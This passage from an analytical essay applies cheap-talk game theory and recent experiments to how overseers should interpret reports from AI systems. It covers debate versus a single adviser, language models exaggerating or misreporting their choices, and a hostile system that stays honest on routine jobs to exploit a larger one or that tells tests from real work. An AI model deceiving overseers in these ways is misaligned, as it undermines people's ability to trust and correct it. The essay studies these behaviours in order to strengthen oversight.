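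Hagenbach and Perez-Richet also describe an experiment by Li and Schipper in which the sender always wanted to look better, as in the unravelling argument. They report that a similar step-by-step model explained the players' behaviour quite well. So people can follow some of this reasoning when a game is simple, but an overseer shouldn't rely on working it out from scratch for each report.

Silence can also be harder to interpret than the unravelling argument suggests. In Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's experiment, receivers did worse when the sender's incentives formed a cycle. For example, a system that rushed either payments or search might benefit if the engineer thinks it rushed the other. If it stays silent, she has no single worst case to assume, but she can still insist on evidence about both.

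A system may also have no evidence to give. Suppose 20% of jobs produce no log, whatever their quality. The system can then hide poor code among these jobs. In equilibrium, it withholds the log when the quality is 1 or 2, and code without a log averages about 2.1. Treating all code without a log as a 1 would be unfair to some honest reports. If every job produced a log automatically, the problem would disappear.

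The engineer must also know what evidence could exist. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet cite an experiment by King and Wallin in which buyers were not suspicious enough when they didn't know what sellers could have disclosed. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't know that a security test exists won't notice that its result is missing. A fixed list of required evidence solves this problem if someone keeps it up to date and counts every missing item as a failure.

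### Two advisers who disagree

An overseer can ask two systems to argue against each other instead of asking one for evidence. In AI debate, each system defends a different answer and a judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to work out what either system is hiding, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This works only if false claims are harder to defend than to refute.

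Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. They make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for the latest experiments with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person judged one pair of statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

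An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o as the advisers. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. Most took part many times, giving 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often judges in the two studies were right before and after hearing the arguments.

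| Study | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Carro and colleagues' study, judges' accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with debate and fell by 2.5 with a single adviser. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it finished only 9 points ahead. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 judges, and with groups of that size, a 9-point gap could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25). Some of the debate group's rise could also be a recovery from an unusually low start.

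The 10-point gap that Rahman and colleagues found was statistically significant overall. Most of it came from people with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing a single adviser. Sceptics were right 69% and 64% of the time, respectively, and the difference was not significant.

The detailed results also show when a single adviser does harm. The combined figures show that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 70% under debate. If judges behaved the same way with a more reliable adviser, they would do better with that adviser than with debate if it argued for the correct answer more than about 70% of the time. Debate therefore protects against a misleading adviser, and is most useful to an overseer who has real doubts about the system's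 honesty.

The comparison also differs from ordinary oversight because the researchers chose which side the adviser took. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that several studies assign positions this way. In ordinary oversight, a coding system chooses what to claim about its code. It might argue for a false claim only when it predicts that the argument will succeed, which could make a single adviser more harmful than these experiments suggest.

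Several judges may do better than one. After a debate, Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments in a vote that gave confident judges more weight, and the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no improvement. Confident judgments were also more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those in the most confident 28%. An overseer could accept the most confident judgments and investigate the rest.

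Replacing the human judges with cheaper AI models is riskier. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

Debate also requires advisers that are actually opposed. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study argued as instructed but weren't trained to win. Training could make debaters better at exposing mistakes, but also better at exploiting a judge's biases. If a company asks two copies of the coding system to debate a release, both may favour a wide release, whichever side each is told to take. It would be safer to use a second system rewarded in training for finding real faults.

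## Which laboratory findings carry over to AI systems

Most of the evidence for level-k models of communication comes from experiments in which students sent one another numbers to earn small sums of money. The students knew how far their interests differed, and they usually had a new partner each round. Few of these conditions hold when an AI system reports to an overseer, so each finding needs a separate check.

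### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a state between 0 and 1, a bias of up to 0.12 and the payoffs, and then sent one message. Each basic prompt was neutral, told the model to maximise its payoff, or stressed honesty.

When the bias was 0, the models reported the exact state. When it was positive, they typically reported the state plus the bias, which is the level-1 sender's rule. At a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

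Students also reveal more than equilibrium predicts, but they are spread over several levels and make more mistakes. The models revealed far more than equilibrium predicts. On a scale where 0 means that a message carries no information and 1 means that it reveals the state fully, their messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. (This average leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules too often.)

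The exaggeration gained the models nothing, because the receiver was a statistical program that had learned from their messages how reports related to states. It subtracted the bias and recovered the true state. A receiver that took the messages at face value would have chosen the action that was best for the models.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models had predicted how a person would interpret their messages. They may have used the number to request the action that was best for them rather than to describe the state. Their messages would then match the level-1 rule even if the models hadn't reasoned about a receiver who believes what it is told.

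The models could also produce more complex messages than they normally sent. When a prompt stated how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, the four reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then stated an impossible number of intervals. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly gave the true ones, in 9% to 35% of messages, so the other models may have been applying a standard formula to whatever number they received. Sending intervals would also have lowered the models' payoffs against this receiver, so the study does not show what they would do if vague messages raised their payoffs.

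In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models, many of them now old, in a situation closer to the game about checking payments or search. Each model chose one of two options, then wrote a message to another player, who chose next. In the main game, one player could win only at the other's expense. The prompt did not mention deception.

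Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often in this game than in one where every payoff was 0, although the effect of payoffs remained significant in only four after correction for multiple tests. Eleven also misreported more often when the message arrived before the other player's choice than when it came too late to affect it. In the two pairs of models that allowed the comparison, the version trained for reasoning misreported more often than the ordinary version.

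The highest rate of misreporting in the main game was about 50%, which is the rate expected of an equilibrium sender, whereas a level-1 sender would lie every time. The models might have been mixing lies and truth deliberately, or they might have been inconsistent. Taylor and Bergen say that it would take much stronger evidence to show that the models were reasoning about a rational partner. Either way, the uniform level-1 behaviour in the number game doesn't extend to this one. As with people, it would be unsafe to assume that a language model's level in one game carries over to another.

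### From numbers to sentences

Senders in most laboratory games can only pick a number, and this restriction might itself cause overcommunication. In equilibrium, a sender should send a vague message, such as "above 0.3", which a single number expresses poorly.

Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this explanation in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*. They recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100, and the receiver earned more the closer her action was to it. The sender wanted an action 80 points above the target in the first 15 rounds and 40 points above it in the last 15. About half of the senders sent a number chosen with a slider, and the rest could type any message they liked.

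Free text made the messages more informative. The correlation between the target and the receiver's action was 0.47 with numeric messages and 0.64 with free text. Although free text allowed senders to be vague, only 4% of typed messages gave an interval, while 72% gave a precise target or suggested a precise action.

At a bias of 80, free text raised the senders' average payoff by about 23 points a round and the receivers' by about 3, though the receivers' gain could easily be chance. A sender can gain without leaving the receiver worse off. Suppose the target is 20, so the receiver's ideal action is 20 and the sender's is 100. A receiver who ignores the message and chooses 0 is 20 points from her own ideal and 100 from the sender's. If the message persuades her to choose 40, she is still 20 points from her ideal but only 60 from the sender's. Free text raised the share of actions that fell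 between the two ideals by about 17 percentage points.

Some senders stressed that they were being honest, and receivers tended to earn more from those messages, so a claim of honesty may have been a useful signal among these students. An overseer shouldn't assume the same of a language model, which can add such a claim to any report.

Minozzi and Woon argue that their results favour limited strategic thinking over a dislike of lying as the cause of overcommunication, because a dislike of lying should not depend on the medium. The argument isn't conclusive, because typing a false sentence may feel worse than moving a slider too far, and they acknowledge that the medium can change how much people dislike lying.

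The result is partly reassuring for AI systems, because it shows that overcommunication doesn't depend on the messages being numbers. But people wrote all the messages. No one has tested how overseers act on free-text reports from a language model with a known bias, and the model's fluency could widen the gap between the sender's gains and the receiver's.

Free text is also harder for researchers to score. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues first analysed the prompts that mentioned intervals, their program treated labels such as "Interval 7" as ordinary quantities. Correcting this error raised the information score of GPT-5.5's messages at the smallest bias from 0.17 to 0.54.

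### Does honesty training act as a cost of lying?

The level-k rules assume that a liar loses nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a loss that rises more and more steeply as the lie gets bigger. This loss could come from audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

A simple version shows how such a cost limits exaggeration. Suppose the system loses the square of the distance between the actual release and the one it wants, plus c times the square of its exaggeration. If the engineer subtracts d from every rating, the system does best to add

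(b + d)/(1 + c).

If there is no penalty for exaggerating, c is 0 and the system always adds b more than the overseer subtracts. Now suppose that b and c are both 1. The system adds 0.5 if the overseer takes its report at face value. If she learns to subtract 0.5, it adds 0.75, and if she learns to subtract 0.75, it adds 0.875. Each increase is smaller than the last, and the exaggeration never exceeds b/c, which is 1 here.

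The penalty for exaggerating also makes the fixed discount work. If the engineer always subtracts 1 from the system's report and the system knows it, the system does best by adding exactly 1, so she recovers the true value. Without the penalty, it would add 2.

This no longer holds near the top of the scale. Kartik shows that when messages have an upper limit, senders with the best news share the highest messages, however large the penalty for lying. Senders with worse news also exaggerate, but each sends a different message, so the receiver can work out the truth. Larger penalties bring reports closer to the truth, and smaller ones lead more senders to share the highest messages. A sender who told the truth in this equilibrium would do worse, because the receiver expects exaggeration and would discount an honest report.

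Honesty training didn't seem to act like this cost in *Truthful AI Advisors*. The models added the full bias at every size tested, and a prompt that stressed honesty made almost no difference. With such a cost, the models would have added less than the full bias, and the prompt would probably have reduced the amount further. A fixed cost for each lie doesn't fit either, since it would have suppressed the smallest exaggerations first.

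Taylor and Bergen's results look more like an aversion to lying. When they added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong", eight of the 18 models misreported significantly less. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting entirely, while Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the kind of lie may also matter. A false statement about which option a model chose is plainly a lie, whereas a rating that is slightly too high could pass for a recommendation.

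Neither study compared a model before and after honesty training, so the effect of the training is untested. Training might also discourage false statements without discouraging omissions. Kartik extends the model to senders who can be vague or silent without penalty. When interests differ widely and the penalty for lying is very large, the outcome approaches unravelling. Overseers of a system that avoids literal lies would therefore need to watch for missing information more than for inflated numbers.

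### When the overseer doesn't know the bias

Receivers in the exaggeration experiments knew b, the difference between the sender's preferred action and their own. An overseer doesn't know what objective the AI system's training produced, and the system's developer may not know either.

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, model investors who are unsure whether an analyst shares their interests. They find that any such doubt prevents even an analyst who does share those interests from revealing everything.

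The engineer's suspicion that a system may be biased gives a system that shares her goals a reason to exaggerate. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the system wants exactly what she wants and a 30% chance that it has a bias of 1 and adds 1 to every rating. Ignoring the ends of the scale, a rating of 4 means a true 4 with probability 70% and a true 3 with probability 30%. With squared losses, she releases at 3.7. That is too low even for the system that shares her goals, so it would do better to raise its ratings slightly.

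Morgan and Stocken also find that, under certain conditions, an analyst who shares the investors' interests can credibly deliver bad news but never good news. A likely reason is that an analyst who wants investors to buy gains little by calling a share poor. By the same logic, an engineer who knows that a system's bias can only favour wide releases should take its warnings more seriously than its praise.

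An overseer may not even know the direction of an AI system's bias. Training that rewarded approval could favour wide releases, while training that heavily penalised failures could favour narrow ones. If biases of +1 and −1 are equally likely, a rating of 4 could mean 3 or 5, so subtracting a fixed amount doesn't help on average, and the overseer has no reason to trust a warning more than praise. Besides acting as a deterrent, random checks would show which way the system's errors tend to go.

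The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* received their bias in the prompt. A deployed system's bias would come from its training, and the system might not be able to state it. The laboratory finding that messages become less informative as interests diverge probably still holds, but an overseer who doesn't know the size of the bias can't use that finding to calculate how much to discount the system's messages.

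### A good record on routine work

Most of the experiments changed partners every round or gave players no feedback, so senders had little chance to build a reputation. An engineer, however, may work with the same AI system for months. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy and can learn only from its past conduct. In Crawford's summary, a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy does so until it has a sufficiently important chance to lie.

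Suppose a hostile system would lose its credibility if the engineer caught it lying, and that its credibility is worth 50 points in later opportunities. It tells the truth whenever a lie would gain it less than 50 points. If lying on routine jobs would gain it at most 20 points, it reports honestly on all of them, as a friendly system would.

If the engineer initially thought there was a 10% chance the system was hostile, 200 honest reports on such jobs should leave her estimate at 10%, because a hostile system waiting for a bigger job would also report honestly on these. The reports are evidence against other possibilities, such as a system that exaggerates out of habit.

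She should therefore check more often where a lie would gain the system more. If the system still loses 180 points when caught, raising its gain from 20 points to 180 raises the checking threshold from 10% to 50%. Sobel's result therefore implies that she should not relax the checks on important work because routine work has gone well.

Raising the stakes gradually can limit the damage from a hostile system's first lie. If the jobs it is given jump in value from 20 points to 500, that lie may do 500 points of damage, whereas if the values rise in small steps, the system may lie and reveal itself on a job worth just over 50. But a system that foresees the larger jobs has more reason to wait for them.

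Some differences between AI systems and human senders help the engineer, while others make her job harder. A system whose objective covers only the current report gains nothing by protecting its reputation, so it may exaggerate on small jobs, where she can easily catch it. She can also run the same system many times on important-looking jobs to which she already knows the answers, although this works only if the system can't tell the tests from real work. But when the developer replaces the model, part of the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

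In Wang and colleagues' experiment, more senders told the truth when they kept the same partner. They may have felt friendly toward the partner, or they may have been building trust to exploit later. None of the experiments with language models as senders tested whether a model would behave honestly on small jobs in order to exploit a large one. Sobel's result is therefore a reason to doubt that a good record proves a system trustworthy, but it isn't evidence of how current systems behave.

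### One sender, many readers

In Cai and Wang's experiment, random pairing helped gains and losses cancel out. When a single model writes to everyone, they cancel out less.

Suppose 100 engineers each subtract 1 from every rating. If each engineer works with a different person, and half of those people add 2 while the rest add nothing, 50 releases are one step too wide and 50 are one step too narrow. If one model writes all the ratings and adds 2 to each, all 100 releases are one step too wide.

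Some indirect evidence suggests that copies of a model would make similar errors. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested models from competing developers, yet the models added nearly identical amounts. Copies of one model should agree at least as closely on the same prompt, although different conversation histories could make them diverge.

Uniform errors are also easier to correct. If a model adds the same amount to every rating, a few checks are enough to find that amount, and the company can tell all 100 engineers what to subtract. With 100 human senders, the company would have to check each one separately. The correction stops working when the model learns to allow for it or the developer releases a new version.

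Scale also affects how much a sender can learn. In the payments-and-search game with a set to 1.4, the sender needs to know whether believers make up more than 42% of readers. It could estimate their share to within about 10 percentage points from 100 independent decisions, and to within about half a point from 30,000. If 100 engineers at a company each read 300 reports a day, they make 30,000 decisions daily, although repeated decisions by the same people are less informative than independent ones. The system could benefit only if a developer trained it on these decisions or gave it access to them. Because people's levels are unstable, scale will probably help a system learn the mix of its readers more than how deeply each one reasons.

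### Where a distrustful reader starts

Crawford's level-k model starts from the literal meaning of messages. Someone who already distrusts AI has to understand a rating before she can reject it, but she may never believe it, even at first.

Suppose an overseer lowers every AI rating by 1 before she considers the system's incentives. A level-1 sender that accounts for this adds b + 1 instead of b, where b is the system's bias, and the later levels also shift by 1. If b is 1, her release decisions look the same as those of a level-1 receiver who started by believing the ratings and reasoned one step.

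Researchers could tell the two readers apart by making a known change in the bias, as with the engineer who follows her manager's rule. Without this test, they could mistake a reader's prejudice for depth of reasoning.

Distrust of a system's competence has a different effect. If an engineer thinks that 30% of ratings are random, she should pull every rating towards the middle of the scale, reading a 5 as 4.4 and a 1 as 1.6. If she ignores ratings altogether, the level-k model can't predict which message a level-1 sender will choose, because the sender does equally well with any of them.

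The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* reported the exact state when they had no bias, which fits the assumption that a level-0 sender is truthful. The assumption that a level-0 receiver believes the message has not been tested on people who read AI reports. Students had differing expectations of ChatGPT and Claude in the guessing game, which suggests that people may not share a single starting point.

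If a system asks for approval without describing its work, the level-0 starting point is random play. A level-1 player then assumes that the other side's choice doesn't depend on what the other side knows, and so overlooks the information in that choice.

Crawford illustrates this with a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues. One of three states, A, B or C, is equally likely to be true. The first player learns only whether it is C, and the second learns only whether it is A. If either refuses the bet, both get 10 points. If both accept, they get the following:

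| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Second player | 0 | 30 | 5 |

A level-1 second player who learns that the state isn't A expects 17.5 points and accepts the bet. A first player who reasons one step further accepts only in state C, so the second player gets 5. In equilibrium nobody bets, but half of the participants did. An engineer makes the second player's mistake if she approves an AI system's request on its average merits without asking in which cases the system would have made it.

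### Verdicts

| Laboratory finding or assumption | What differs with an AI sender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Senders reveal more than equilibrium predicts | Models told their bias reveal even more | Carries over, at least in simple games |
| Senders are spread over several levels | Models mostly followed the level-1 rule in the number game but not in the two-option game | Changes with the task |
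| Senders lie more when it pays | Many models do too, but not all | Partly carries over |
| Free text makes messages more informative and helps senders most | A model writes more fluently than most people | Untested with AI writers and human readers |
| A cost of lying limits exaggeration | Reminders about honesty reduced outright lies in some models but hardly affected inflated numbers | Untested for honesty training itself |
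| Receivers know the bias | Overseers may not know its size or direction | Changes: a calculated discount is unreliable |
| A hostile sender waits for a lie that pays enough | The system may not value its reputation, and overseers can rerun it on test jobs | Untested, but routine work is still weak evidence about important work |
| Gains and losses cancel across random pairs | One model writes to many readers, and its copies probably err alike | Changes, on indirect evidence |
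| Receivers start from literal belief | Some may distrust AI before they consider its incentives | Untested |
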